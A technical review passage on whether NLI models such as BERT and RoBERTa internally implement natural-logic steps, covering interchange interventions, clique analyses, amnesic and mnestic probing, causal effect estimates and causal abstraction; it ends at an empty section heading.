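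The new state comes from another input because nobody knows what *forward* looks like as a list of 768 numbers. If BERT has a code for forward, a run on a forward pair should contain it. Sentences differ in length, so Geiger and colleagues identify a location by its role, such as the hypothesis noun at layer 3, which exists in every MoNLI pair.

One of Potts's examples, with the sentences filled out, shows what a successful swap would look like. The base pair is "This is not a tree" and "This is not an elm". The relation from "tree" to "elm" is reverse, "not" turns it into forward, and the label is entailment. The source pair is "A pug runs" and "A dog runs". Its relation is forward, it contains no "not", and its label is also entailment. Suppose we run INFER on the base pair but replace the relation with the source's just before the check for "not". The relation is then forward, "not" turns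 it into reverse, and the label becomes neutral. If a vector in BERT carries the lexical relation, copying it from the run on the source pair into the run on the base pair should also change BERT's label from entailment to neutral.

This is a demanding case because both pairs have the label entailment to begin with. Suppose the vector carried the final label instead of the lexical relation. Copying it would then replace *entailment* with *entailment*, and nothing would change. The label would also stay the same if later layers ignored the vector. Other sources are less informative, as the predictions for the same base show:

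| Source pair | Source's relation | Label if the vector carries the relation | Label if it carries the final label | Label if later layers ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pug runs → A dog runs | forward | neutral | entailment | entailment |
| A dog runs → A pug runs | reverse | entailment | neutral | entailment |
| This is not a pug → This is not a dog | forward | neutral | neutral | entailment |
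| This is not a dog → This is not a pug | reverse | entailment | entailment | entailment |

The source pair must have the opposite relation from the base pair to rule out a vector that later layers ignore. Exactly one of the two pairs must contain "not" to rule out a vector that carries the final label. The alternative to INFER that exchanges the two words under "not" before comparing them should also produce a state that carries the final label. Swaps between plain and negated pairs can therefore distinguish this algorithm from INFER, which no test set could do.

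Geiger and colleagues write the condition for a successful swap as an equation:

BERT<sub>L(i)→L(j)</sub>(i) = INFER<sub>lexrel(i)→lexrel(j)</sub>(i)

Here i is the base, j is the source, L(i) is BERT's vector at the chosen location when it processes i, and lexrel(i) is the relation that INFER computes for i. The left side is BERT's label for the base after the source's vector replaces the base's. The right side is INFER's label for the base after the source's relation replaces the base's. BERT *implements* INFER on a set of examples if the equation holds for every base and every source in the set. Taken literally, this definition allows an example to be its own source, so BERT must also label each example correctly when nothing is replaced. Later work develops this matching of interventions into a general theory called causal abstraction.

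A failed swap is harder to interpret than a successful one. Suppose the adding network's output used the average of L2 and L3 instead of L3 alone. Copying only L3 from the source would give 5 + 6.5 = 11.5, which is neither the old answer nor the one the program predicts. The network would still compute and use x + y, but replacing that sum would require copying both units. BERT could also spread the lexical relation over several vectors. If a swap at the hypothesis noun fails, the relation may be stored elsewhere or only partly at that noun, or BERT may not compute it at all.

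### Seven million swaps at one location

Geiger and colleagues ran this test on the BERT they had fine-tuned on negated pairs. Using each of MoNLI's 2,678 examples as a source for every example takes about 7.2 million swaps at a single location, or roughly 260 million across all 36 candidate locations. That was too many to run, so they tried randomly chosen swaps at each location and then ran the full set at the one where compatible examples clustered most, the hypothesis noun at layer 3.

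The equation did not hold for all of MoNLI. They had expected this, because they had made the simplifying assumption that BERT keeps the relation in the same place for every example. So they looked for the largest subset on which it did hold. They treated the results as a graph, with a point for each example and a line between two examples if the swaps in both directions gave the labels that INFER predicts. A group of points in which every two are joined is called a *clique*, so each clique is a set of examples among which every swap gives the predicted label.

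Every pair of examples in a clique must be compatible. If example A is compatible with B, and B with C, but a single swap between A and C fails, the three do not form a clique. Finding the largest clique in a graph of this size is generally infeasible, because no known method does it efficiently. Geiger and colleagues instead used a greedy search, which makes the best-looking choice at each step and never goes back. They first counted each example's "causal" lines, those for which a swap changes BERT's label. They removed the example with the fewest, and repeated this until every remaining example had at least a set minimum. Then they removed the examples with the fewest lines of any kind until only a clique was left. They tried minimums between 1 and 10 and kept the best results.

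The search found separate subsets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. The largest contains 9,506 ordered pairs of a base and a different source, and BERT gave the predicted label for all of them. If the vector had carried the relation for every example, and BERT had made no mistakes, the search would have found a single subset of 2,678 examples. The largest subset found is 3.7% of that size, and the four together are 9.1%.

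The 98 examples are also concentrated on a few kinds of noun. Geiger and colleagues grouped them by what they call hyponyms. Strictly, a hyponym is the narrower term of a pair, but the words they list, such as "person", "food" and "dog", are evidently the broader ones. MoNLI has 69 of these words. The 98 examples contain only 13 of them, while random samples of 98 consistently contained more than 30.

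They write that it is hard to say exactly what to conclude about BERT from this. BERT may have a shared code for the relation across some families of nouns and different codes for others. That would be more general than the list of memorised pairs, but much less general than INFER, which has one value for all of them. Alternatively, BERT may have a general code that the experiment only partly captured. Geiger and colleagues searched one location thoroughly, but BERT might form the relation elsewhere for other nouns. It might also use parts of several vectors, which swapping one whole vector would not capture. A greedy search can also miss a larger clique.

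### Could chance produce subsets of this size?

Geiger and colleagues compare their subsets with a random graph to show that the subsets did not arise by chance. The random graph has the same 2,678 points, and each pair of points is joined with probability 1/2. They say that for any size above 20, the expected number of cliques of that size is less than 10⁻⁸. The following check of this argument is this report's own.

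For the expected number of cliques of size k among n examples, the paper prints the formula C(n, k) × 2<sup>C(k, 2)</sup>, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The exponent has the wrong sign. A group of k examples contains C(k, 2) pairs, and it is a clique only if all of them are joined, which has a probability of one half multiplied by itself C(k, 2) times. The correct formula is:

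E(k) = C(n, k) × 2<sup>−C(k, 2)</sup>

For k = 21, there are about 1.7 × 10⁵² ways to choose the examples. Each choice contains 210 pairs, and the chance that all of them are joined is about 6.1 × 10⁻⁶⁴. The expected number of cliques is therefore about 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹, well below 10⁻⁸. The printed formula would give about 3 × 10¹¹⁵, but the stated bound is correct, so the sign in the formula is evidently a misprint.

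The baseline is a bigger problem. Coin flips are a reasonable model of a network whose label becomes random after a swap, though they join too many pairs, since two examples need successful swaps in both directions. But they are a poor model of a network that does not use the swapped vector. A swap never changes that network's labels, which is exactly what INFER predicts when the source and base have the same relation. Every noun pair appears in MoNLI in both orders, so 1,339 examples have a forward relation and 1,339 have a reverse one. If BERT labelled them all correctly but did not use the vector, the graph would contain two cliques of 1,339 examples each. About half of all pairs would be joined, as in the random graph, but the cliques would be far larger than the subset of 98.

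Geiger and colleagues note that a subset with only one relation proves nothing, so their search keeps only cliques with at least one causal line, which guarantees that both relations occur. But their random graph doesn't take this into account. Only swaps between examples with opposite relations can show whether BERT uses a vector, and the number of such swaps depends on how the subset is divided. The 98 examples form 2,401 pairs with opposite relations if 49 are forward and 49 are reverse, but only 97 if 97 are forward and one is reverse.

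A fairer baseline would count every same-relation pair as compatible and use coin flips only for the others. A single reverse example would then be compatible by luck with about 670 forward ones, and together they would form a clique nearly seven times as large as the 98-example clique that Geiger and colleagues found. A subset of 97 forward examples and one reverse example would therefore be no evidence. But a clique of 98 with at least six examples of the rarer relation would occur by chance less than once in a trillion graphs. The result is therefore convincing if the largest subset has a reasonable mix of relations, but neither its size nor the search's guarantee of at least one causal line establishes that it does.

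The search did not require a subset to include both plain and negated pairs. If a subset had only one kind, a vector that carried the final label would pass every swap as well as one that carried the lexical relation.

The size of a clique can also make a network look worse than it is. If 90% of all pairs of MoNLI examples were compatible and the failures were scattered at random, most people would call that a good match with INFER, but the largest clique would contain only about 85 examples. The subset of 98 therefore gives little idea of how often BERT follows INFER across the whole dataset. Later studies usually report the share of swaps that give the predicted label, which measures this more directly.

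### How the claim changed between versions

The study first appeared as a preprint with a different test for a module. That test compared two ways of changing the base, one inside the network and one in the text, and did not involve INFER's predictions. In the example with trees and pugs, the change inside the network again copies the vector from the source. The change in the text puts the source's nouns into the base's sentences, giving "This is not a pug" and "This is not a dog". The swap succeeded if BERT gave the same label in both cases. Some swaps in a set also had to change the label, since otherwise there would be no sign that the vector matters.

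The November workshop version uses INFER's label as the standard of comparison. The two tests usually agree, because INFER's predicted label after a swap is also the correct label for the sentences with the new nouns. They disagree only when BERT gets those sentences wrong.

This matters for a network that has a module but uses it badly. Before fine-tuning, BERT mislabelled nearly all the negated pairs, much as if it ignored "not". Suppose it did ignore "not" and one of its vectors carried the lexical relation perfectly. Changing the vector would then always give the same label as changing the nouns, so BERT would pass the earlier test. It would fail the later test for every negated base, because the label would be wrong each time. The earlier test checks whether the information from the two nouns comes together in one place, whatever BERT does with it afterwards. The later test also requires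 BERT to combine that information with "not" as INFER does. A vector that held the two nouns themselves and left later layers to work out the relation would pass both tests. Later experiments on MoNLI examine this possibility.

Although the definition changed, both versions report subsets of 98, 63, 47 and 37. Geiger and colleagues claim less on the basis of these numbers in the published version. In the abstract of the first version, they write that BERT embeds "modular, general theories of lexical entailment relations", and in its title, *Modular Representation Underlies Systematic Generalization*, they attribute BERT's success on new nouns to these representations. In the published title, they write that NLI models "partially embed" such theories, and they drop the claim about generalisation.

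The more modest title fits the evidence better. The largest consistent subset covers under 4% of the examples and a fifth of the noun groups, which is hard to call a general theory. Geiger and colleagues also ran the swaps on only one kind of network. ESIM and the others also passed the test on new nouns, but without swaps in those networks, we can't tell whether they used a similar module.

The swaps also cover only half of INFER. They replace the lexical relation and leave "not" as it is in the base, so they do not show whether BERT has a separate state for the context that reverses the relation.

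## Are word relations and sentence context represented separately?

In studies from 2021 to 2024, Julia Rozanova, André Freitas and colleagues at the University of Manchester looked for both the lexical relation and the context that can reverse it. They ask whether the context as a whole is upward or downward monotone, rather than whether it contains "not". Checking only for "not" would misclassify "You can't live without ___", which is upward because its two negations cancel out. They built a small logic on this idea, in which each context is a single symbol marked upward or downward, and proved that the logic derives all and only the valid conclusions.

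### Crossing contexts with word pairs

*Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI* (Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) introduces NLI-XY, a dataset for studying the two features separately. Rozanova and colleagues built it by putting word pairs, such as "fruit" and "raspberries", into the gap in every context that they fit grammatically, such as "I did not eat any ___ for breakfast". The contexts come from Yanaka and colleagues' monotonicity datasets. Most of the pairs come from MoNLI, and the rest are phrases like "brown sugar" and "sugar". Each context is labelled upward or downward, and each pair is labelled forward, reverse or neither.

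Some of the resulting sentences are odd. "I did not swim in a person" entails "I did not swim in an Irishman", but nobody would say either. Rozanova and colleagues accept such sentences because the inference depends only on the two labels. They split the contexts and pairs into training, development and test sets before combining them, so no test context or test pair appears in a probe's training data.

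The test set has 5,356 sentence pairs, 2,708 with upward contexts and 2,648 with downward ones. Forward and reverse pairs are equally common in both groups. These counts imply that a network would score 60.2% if it judged every word relation correctly but treated every context as upward, because it would get all the upward examples right, plus the downward ones whose words are unrelated. Always answering "not entailed" would score 59.5%.

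### What probes can read before and after training

Rozanova and colleagues tested BERT trained on SNLI and two larger models, RoBERTa and BART, trained on MNLI. They tested each model again after further training on HELP, Yanaka and colleagues' set of mostly downward inferences. For each example, they joined the final-layer vectors of the two differing words and trained linear probes on the result to predict either the word relation or the direction of the context. As a control task, they gave each word pair or context a random label.

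The table shows the accuracy of the most selective probes and the network's own accuracy on NLI-XY, in per cent. Always guessing the most common answer would score about 40% for the relation and 51% for the context.

| Network | Relation probe | Context probe | Network's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 84 | 59 | 59.0 |
| RoBERTa + HELP | 76 | 84 | 80.7 |
| BART | 64 | 70 | 60.6 |
| BART + HELP | 70 | 73 | 79.3 |
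| BERT | 51 | 73 | 49.1 |
| BERT + HELP | 51 | 73 | 44.8 |

Before training on HELP, RoBERTa and BART score almost exactly as a network would if it treated every context as upward. When Rozanova and colleagues plotted the errors by context and word pair, they also found that the networks trained on MNLI consistently followed the word relation, even in downward contexts, where this gives the wrong answer.

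The researchers conclude that clearer encoding of context monotonicity seems to go with better performance. RoBERTa's results fit this well. Its context probe was barely better than guessing before HELP and reached 84% afterwards, while RoBERTa's accuracy rose by more than 20 points. BART's results fit much less well, because its accuracy rose by 19 points but its context probe improved only from 70% to 73%. Before HELP, a probe could already read the direction of the context from BART's vectors, even though BART's predictions didn't reflect it.

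Probing the final-layer word vectors is also a problem, because the classifiers in BERT and RoBERTa don't read them. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) probed the CLS vector instead. For RoBERTa, the probes identified the context with 75.4% accuracy before the network was trained on HELP and 87.7% after. Accuracy for the relation was about 80% both times. The two studies trained their probes differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, RoBERTa's CLS vector evidently contained a good deal of information about the context before training on HELP, though the network's labels hardly reflected it.

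### Features that the task does not need

A network can encode information that its task doesn't require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this by training NLI networks on data in which a feature could not help with the task. For one experiment they selected the 69,652 MNLI training pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense, so tense carried no information about the label. They trained other networks on the same amount of ordinary MNLI data, then trained probes to tell past from present tense in new sentences.

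The two kinds of network gave nearly identical results. With a BiLSTM that averages its states over the sentence, the probe scored 82.8% after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training, where guessing would score 50%. Scores were also nearly identical for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object. Memorising words can't explain these scores, because the probes' training and test sentences used different words for the feature being tested.

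Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started the networks from random vectors instead of GloVe, the tense probes' accuracy fell to about 63%, which was still above chance, and again barely differed between the two kinds of training data. In another test, with artificial strings, the label depended only on each string's first letter, and a "c" appeared at random in half of the strings. Probes could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in networks with fewer hidden units.

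These networks were CBOW and BiLSTM models, not transformers like BERT, RoBERTa and BART. But those transformers are also first trained on ordinary text, which may well leave traces of negation and quantifiers in their vectors whether or not NLI training uses them. Ravichander and colleagues suggest intervening on the vectors instead of relying on probes.

### Removing a feature, or keeping only that feature

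One such intervention starts from the probe itself. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed deleting whatever a probe can read and checking whether the network's behaviour changes. Rozanova and colleagues applied this to the CLS vector as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict a feature, such as the direction of the context. The probe depends only on the vector's components along one or a few directions.
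2. Remove those components from every vector.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, remove its directions too, and repeat until new probes do no better than guessing.
4. Give the altered vectors to the network's own classifier and measure its accuracy.

As a simple example, suppose a vector has only two numbers, (3, 5), and the probe uses only the first. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, 5). In general, if R<sub>i</sub> picks out the part of a vector x that lies along the directions of the i-th probe, the altered vector is:

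x<sub>amnesic</sub> = x − (R<sub>0</sub> + R<sub>1</sub> + … + R<sub>n</sub>)x

Elazar and colleagues infer that the network was using the feature if removing it lowers accuracy more than removing the same number of random directions does, and that it wasn't if accuracy doesn't fall.

NLI-XY tests this reasoning well because its labels depend on two known features. The table shows results, in per cent, for RoBERTa after training on HELP. "Both combined" means the probes predicted the relation and the context together.

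| Feature removed | Probe before | Probe after | Network before | Network after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word relation | 80.6 | 40.2 | 79.8 | 79.9 |
| Context direction | 87.7 | 41.4 | 79.8 | 79.7 |
| Both combined | 64.5 | 20.5 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| Entailment label | 78.1 | 40.6 | 79.8 | 78.2 |

The probes could no longer detect the features, but the network's accuracy hardly changed. Rozanova and colleagues blame the method for this result. They reject the face-value interpretation that RoBERTa predicts entailment without using the relation, the context or even the label.

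The first two rows are less surprising than they seem. They describe the network's final classification layer as linear, so it adds up evidence from different directions. Such a layer can't reverse one feature's effect depending on the value of another, so it couldn't work out the label from a relation and a context that were still separate. The layers below must already have combined them. INFER also no longer needs the original relation once it has the final one. Removing the relation at the end therefore reveals little about whether the network used it earlier.

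That doesn't explain the last row. A linear classifier that still gets 78% of the labels right is itself a successful linear probe for the label, yet the new probes scored only about 41%, roughly the score for always answering "entailment". The probes may have missed directions that still carried the label, since they had few training examples for such long vectors. Or the classifier may not be linear. RoBERTa's standard classifier has a nonlinear hidden layer, so it can use information that linear probes can't find.

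Rozanova and colleagues attribute this to the size of the vectors. RoBERTa's CLS vector has 1,024 numbers, and a feature with two or three possible values gives each probe only a few directions to remove. If the vector stores the same information many times over, most of it survives the removal. They also found that removing small numbers of random directions consistently had no effect on accuracy. The comparison with random directions is therefore uninformative, because neither kind of removal affects accuracy.

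There were exceptions in other networks. A RoBERTa that the group had fine-tuned twice lost 16.5 points when they removed the entailment label, as expected. Removing both features together raised the score of BERT with HELP by 13.7 points, from 45.8% to 59.4%. Always answering "not entailed" would score about the same, so the gain probably doesn't reflect better reasoning.

Because removing a few directions changes so little, Rozanova and colleagues also tried the opposite, which they call *mnestic* probing. They keep the directions that the probes found and delete everything else:

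x<sub>mnestic</sub> = (R<sub>0</sub> + R<sub>1</sub> + … + R<sub>n</sub>)x

In the two-number example, this leaves (3, 0). They then added the probes' directions back one step at a time and measured the network's accuracy after each step. If the classifier uses a feature, accuracy should recover faster when that feature's directions are added back than when random ones are.

Accuracy rose sharply when Rozanova and colleagues kept the directions for the entailment label or for both features combined, and nearly as sharply when they kept those for the word relation. It also rose with the context directions, but not much faster than with directions from the original vector in general, so they don't claim that the classifier depends on the context directions.

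Results from the random comparisons varied widely. Sometimes as few as three random directions were enough to match the full vector's accuracy, and sometimes accuracy was far lower. A single random baseline could therefore make an important feature look irrelevant by chance, so the researchers recommend using several. They also warn that accuracy will tend to rise as more directions are restored, whichever they are, so only the speed of the rise is informative.

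Their other warning, that a probe's directions can carry correlated features, matters most for the word relation. The label also depends on the context, so if the relation probe's directions carried only the relation, no classifier could get more than about 60% of the labels right from them. Any accuracy above that would have to come from something else in the same directions, perhaps the label itself.

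Neither method shows that the two features are represented separately. Testing this would require removing the relation and checking whether a probe could still detect the context, and vice versa. Rozanova and colleagues tracked only the feature they removed and the final label.

### Changing the sentence instead of the vector

Another way to find out whether a feature matters is to change it in the text. Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2023), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models*, replaced either the context or the word pair in NLI-XY examples and counted how often a network's label changed. Some replacements change the correct label and others don't:

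| Replacement | Example before | Example after | Should the label change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context, new direction | You can't live without fruit → … strawberries | All fruit study English → All strawberries … | yes |
| Context, same direction | He has no interest in seafood → … oysters | I don't want to argue about this in front of seafood → … oysters | no |
| Words, new relation | There's a cat on the pc → … machine | There's a cat on the tree → … fruit tree | yes |
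| Words, same relation | There are no students yet → … first-year students | There are no people yet → … women | no |

They call the share of labels that change when they should the *total causal effect*, and want it close to 100%. The share that change when they shouldn't is the *direct causal effect* of the surface wording, and should be close to zero. Each figure comes from between 14,270 and 25,960 replacements. These are the results in per cent, including the context figures from the sequel, *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models* (2024):

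| Network | Context: should change | Context: should not | Words: should change | Words: should not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 8.1 | 10.7 | 61.3 | 34.3 |
| RoBERTa + HELP | 82.8 | 16.3 | 75.4 | 27.6 |
| RoBERTa, four benchmarks | 9.3 | 9.3 | 68.2 | 29.4 |
| BART | 13.0 | 13.6 | 61.8 | 34.2 |
| BART + HELP | 79.1 | 18.9 | 76.6 | 26.8 |
| BERT | 46.8 | 41.2 | 35.0 | 34.1 |
| BERT + HELP | 48.5 | 40.6 | 36.1 | 33.2 |

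Before training on HELP, RoBERTa changed its label in only 8.1% of the cases where the new context changed the correct label, slightly less often than when the correct label stayed the same. After training on HELP, it did so in 82.8%. Simply adding training data doesn't have this effect, since a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI, MNLI and two other benchmarks changed its label in only 9.3% of these cases.

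Training on HELP also improved how the networks handle words. RoBERTa changed its label more often when the relation between the words changed, and less often when the words changed but their relation stayed the same. In the 2021 study, its relation probe's score had fallen from 84% to 76% after the same kind of training, so the relation became harder for a probe to read from the word vectors even though it had more effect on the label.

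Even so, the networks don't treat all word pairs that share a relation the same way. RoBERTa with HELP changed its label more than a quarter of the time even when the new words had the same relation as the old ones. Some of these changes may come from the odd sentences in NLI-XY or from word relations that RoBERTa never learned, but a single general value for *forward* would not produce them. The changes fit better with the small, noun-specific subsets that Geiger and colleagues found in BERT.

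The figures also show that the errors of RoBERTa with HELP depend more on which words are in the sentence than on the context. There are only two labels, so when the correct label changes, the network gets exactly one of the two examples right if its own label stays the same, and both or neither right if its label changes. A new context therefore turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, about 17% of the time, compared with about 25% for new words.

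BERT's results deserve little weight. Its labels changed almost as often when they should have stayed the same as when they should have changed, but this BERT scored only 76.6% on SNLI, the data it was trained on, even with neutral and contradiction merged into a single label. Geiger and colleagues' BERT did much better with all three labels. Rozanova and colleagues mention that published networks order their labels differently and that a mix-up is always possible, which might have happened here.

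The improvement from HELP came with a large drop in accuracy on MNLI, again scored with two labels. RoBERTa fell from about 94% to 67%, close to what it would score by always answering "not entailed", and BART fell from 94% to 80%. These scores merge neutral and contradiction, so confusion between those two labels can't explain the drop. Rozanova and colleagues suggest that any training that discourages shortcuts may lower benchmark scores. But a network that had only added a step for downward contexts should have kept most of its other abilities, as Geiger and colleagues' BERT did on SNLI.

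Experiments that only change the text can't isolate a context's direction as an intermediate result, however much data they use, because changing the direction also changes the context's words. Rozanova and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa before HELP predicts "entailment" directly from a forward relation, whatever the context, and its scores fit that explanation. After HELP, several explanations fit. RoBERTa might find the relation and the direction separately and then combine them, as INFER does, or it might swap the two words in downward contexts before comparing them. To tell these apart, researchers would have to intervene on the network's internal states, including those that might carry the context's direction.

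## Does the separation extend to sentences with several quantifiers?

INFER has only two steps, and BERT followed them consistently on small groups of MoNLI examples. A sentence like "Not every sad baker fairly admits not every odd idea" needs many more steps, because its quantifiers and modifiers all affect what follows from it. Geiger and colleagues built a dataset of such sentences, Multiply Quantified NLI (MQNLI), for their 2019 study of fair generalisation tasks. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues used interchange interventions to look inside BERT for the steps of the natural logic algorithm for these sentences.

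### A dataset with a known algorithm

Every MQNLI sentence follows one template: quantifier, adjective, noun, negation, adverb, verb, quantifier, adjective, noun. The quantifiers are "some", "every", "no" and "not every". The adjectives, the adverb and the negation are optional. Nouns, verbs and modifiers each come from lists of 100 words, and those in the same position in the premise and the hypothesis are either identical or unrelated. The difficulty therefore lies in combining the words, since a network needs to know almost nothing about their meanings. The template allows more than 10²⁶ different premise-hypothesis pairs.

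In one MQNLI example, the premise is "Not every sad baker fairly admits not every odd idea" and the hypothesis is "Some baker does not admit no idea". The premise means that at least one sad baker fairly admits every odd idea. The hypothesis means that at least one baker admits at least one idea. The label is entailment, since the dataset assumes that odd ideas exist.

The algorithm reaches this label by comparing the two sentences phrase by phrase, from small phrases to large ones:

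| Part compared | Premise | Hypothesis | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object noun phrase | odd idea | idea | forward |
| Adverb and verb | fairly admits | admits | forward |
| Verb phrase with object | fairly admits not every odd idea | admits no idea | reverse |
| The same with any negation | fairly admits not every odd idea | does not admit no idea | cover |
| Subject noun phrase | sad baker | baker | forward |
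| Whole sentence | Not every sad baker … | Some baker … | forward (entailment) |

*Cover*, one of MacCartney and Manning's seven relations, means that everything fits at least one of the two descriptions, as with "animal" and "nonhuman". Here, anyone who doesn't fit the premise's verb phrase must fit the hypothesis's. If the premise is true, some sad baker doesn't fit its verb phrase. That baker must then fit the hypothesis's, so the hypothesis is also true.

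The quantifiers in the two sentences often differ, and MacCartney and Manning's rules don't cover every such case. Their logic treats "some dog eats" and "every dog does not eat" as independent, although exactly one of them is true. Geiger and colleagues therefore added a rule for each pair of operators, which they call a *joint projectivity signature*. The signature for "every" and "some" takes the relation between two phrases and returns the relation that holds after "every" is put before the first and "some" before the second. For example, "animal" is broader than "dog", so "every animal" entails "some dog". There are 16 signatures for the four quantifiers.

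The 2019 paper attributes the labels to a theorem prover, Prover9, while the 2021 paper attributes them to the algorithm. The difference should not matter, because a simple learner that memorises the algorithm's steps matched the prover's labels perfectly.

### BERT does about as well as a network built for the task

The hardest split has 500,000 training examples and contains only the combinations that a fair test requires. The three labels are equally common, so guessing would score about 33%. These are the test scores from the two studies, in per cent:

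| Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 46.32 |
| CBOW | 53.99 |
| CompTreeNN | 80.21 |
| BERT | 88.50 |
| CompTreeNTN | 90.32 |

The two CompTree networks have the algorithm's tree built in and combine the premise and hypothesis at each node. CompTreeNTN uses a more powerful function to combine them than CompTreeNN. The 2021 paper treats CompTreeNN as an idealised upper bound and notes that BERT exceeds it, but its table omits CompTreeNTN. The comparison is also uneven because the tree networks' scores are averages over five runs, while BERT's score comes from the run that did best on separate development data. It is fairer to say that BERT, with no tree in its design, does about as well as networks that have one.

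The BiLSTM got 99.42% of its training examples right, so it evidently memorised them without learning how to combine the parts. BERT depended on its pretraining, scoring only about 49% when Geiger and colleagues started it from random weights.

### Causal abstraction

To ask whether BERT works through the tree, we need a general definition of what it means for a network to follow an algorithm. The 2021 paper starts from an addition example like Potts's, in which the algorithm computes x + y and then adds z. With the base input (1, 2, 3), the algorithm outputs 6. Replacing its intermediate sum with the 9 from the source input (4, 5, 6) changes the output to 9 + 3 = 12. If a network stores x + y at some location L, replacing the state at L with the state from the source input should also give 12.

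For an algorithm C with a variable V, and a network N with a location L, the general condition is:

C<sub>V←s</sub>(b) = N<sub>L←s</sub>(b) for every base b and source s

This is the equation that Geiger, Richardson and Potts used for INFER, extended to any algorithm. The left side is the algorithm's output after the swap, and the right side is the network's. An *alignment* is the hypothesis that L corresponds to V, and researchers may have to try many before finding one that works.

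If matching interventions always have matching effects, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network. The 2021 paper takes its formal definition from work on causal models by Beckers and Halpern. It divides the network's states into groups, one for each variable of the algorithm and one for states that the algorithm ignores. A function τ translates the states in each group into a value of the corresponding variable. Each intervention i on the network then has a counterpart ω(i) on the algorithm, and the definition requires that:

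τ(N<sub>i</sub>) = C<sub>ω(i)</sub>

Here N<sub>i</sub> stands for all the network's states after the intervention, and C<sub>ω(i)</sub> for all the algorithm's values after the corresponding intervention. Intervening on the network and then translating its states into the algorithm's values must give the same result as intervening on the algorithm. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes an algorithm that meets this condition as a faithful proxy for the network.

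The algorithm can have far fewer connections than the network. The adding network's state at L might receive input from z, or even correlate with it, as long as the swaps have the predicted effects. This matters for BERT because every vector above the bottom layer depends on every word.

Networks that learn from examples rarely meet the condition perfectly. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), which members of the same group proposed in 2022, measures how closely they come:

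IIA = swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's output ÷ all swaps tested

If 900,000 of a million swaps give the predicted output, IIA is 90%. If every example serves only as its own source, the swaps change nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy. Unlike the size of the largest clique, IIA does not drop sharply after a few scattered failures. But it includes swaps that shouldn't change the output, so a network whose output doesn't depend on the location can score well above zero. Researchers can avoid this by also reporting IIA for only the swaps that should change the output.

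*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023; published in the Journal of Machine Learning Research in 2025) extends the theory to variables that share neurons. Earlier definitions gave each variable its own group of neurons. In one example, a small model stores two inputs as the coordinates of a point, measured along axes tilted by 20 degrees. Each stored number depends on both inputs, so swapping one number alone changes the values of both inputs. Rotating the axes back, swapping one coordinate and rotating forward again replaces exactly one input. The theory allows such interventions if they behave like ordinary replacements, which means that interventions on different variables give the same result in either order and a second intervention on the same variable overrides the first.

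The paper also breaks abstraction down into three operations. In the search for INFER in BERT, these are ignoring most of BERT's vectors, treating the 768 numbers of one vector as a single variable, and treating all the vectors for forward pairs as a single value. In this framework, IIA is a special case of a broader measure of approximate abstraction. Amnesic probing and activation patching also fit the framework, which makes it easier to see which hypothesis each method tests.

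Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use causal abstraction to address the philosophical question of what it takes for a system to implement a computation in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. On such an account, whether BERT implements a step of natural logic depends on the effects of changing its states, so experiments can help settle the question.

### Which steps appeared in BERT

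The MQNLI algorithm has 14 intermediate nodes. Nine compare words in the same position, such as the two verbs or the two quantifiers, and five compare larger phrases. Geiger and colleagues tested each node separately, using a reduced algorithm that computes only that node before the final label. They tried locations above the relevant words and above BERT's special tokens, at all 11 layers below the top one.

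In the example with the bakers, the object noun phrases "odd idea" and "idea" have a forward relation. A source with unrelated phrases, such as "book" and "chair", should change the label to neutral, because a baker who fairly admits every book need not admit any chair. A source with a reverse relation should leave the label as entailment. Geiger and colleagues call a swap *impactful* if the algorithm predicts a new label, as it does for "book" and "chair".

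They used 1,000 examples that the network had labelled correctly, which gives a million ordered pairs of base and source at each location. As in the MoNLI study, they looked for the largest clique that included at least one impactful swap. The table shows the size of the largest clique at the best location for each node, as a percentage of the 1,000 examples, and whether the training data included labels for that comparison.

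| Parts compared | Labelled in training? | BERT | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object noun phrases | yes | 38.3 | 0.7 |
| Negation | no | 21.4 | 0.7 |
| Object adjectives | yes | 14.1 | 0.9 |
| Subject quantifiers | no | 13.1 | 0.7 |
| Verb phrases with object and any negation | yes | 11.8 | 0.9 |
| Verbs | yes | 11.4 | 0.4 |
| Adverb and verb | yes | 11.4 | 0.4 |
| Object nouns | yes | 8.8 | 0.7 |
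| Adverbs | yes | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| Object quantifiers | no | 7.3 | 0.9 |
| Subject noun phrases | yes | 6.7 | 1.0 |
| Subject adjectives | yes | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| Subject nouns | yes | 5.5 | 1.2 |

The published table omits the fourteenth node, which compares the verb phrases with their objects but without negation.

The best result is for the object noun phrases, at layer 4 above the premise's object adjective ("odd" in the example). On 383 of the 1,000 examples, every swap at this location gave the label that the algorithm predicts. This is what the paper means when it says that BERT "partially realizes" the algorithm's structure. For the other nodes in the table, the largest subset was between 5.5% and 21.4%. The same kind of comparison gave very different results for object noun phrases (38.3%) and subject noun phrases (6.7%).

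Probing would not have revealed this contrast between locations. Geiger and colleagues could decode the relation between the object noun phrases at nearly every location they probed, and correcting for selectivity made no qualitative difference. When they instead measured how often impactful swaps succeeded, only a few locations stood out.

### How much does 38.3% show?

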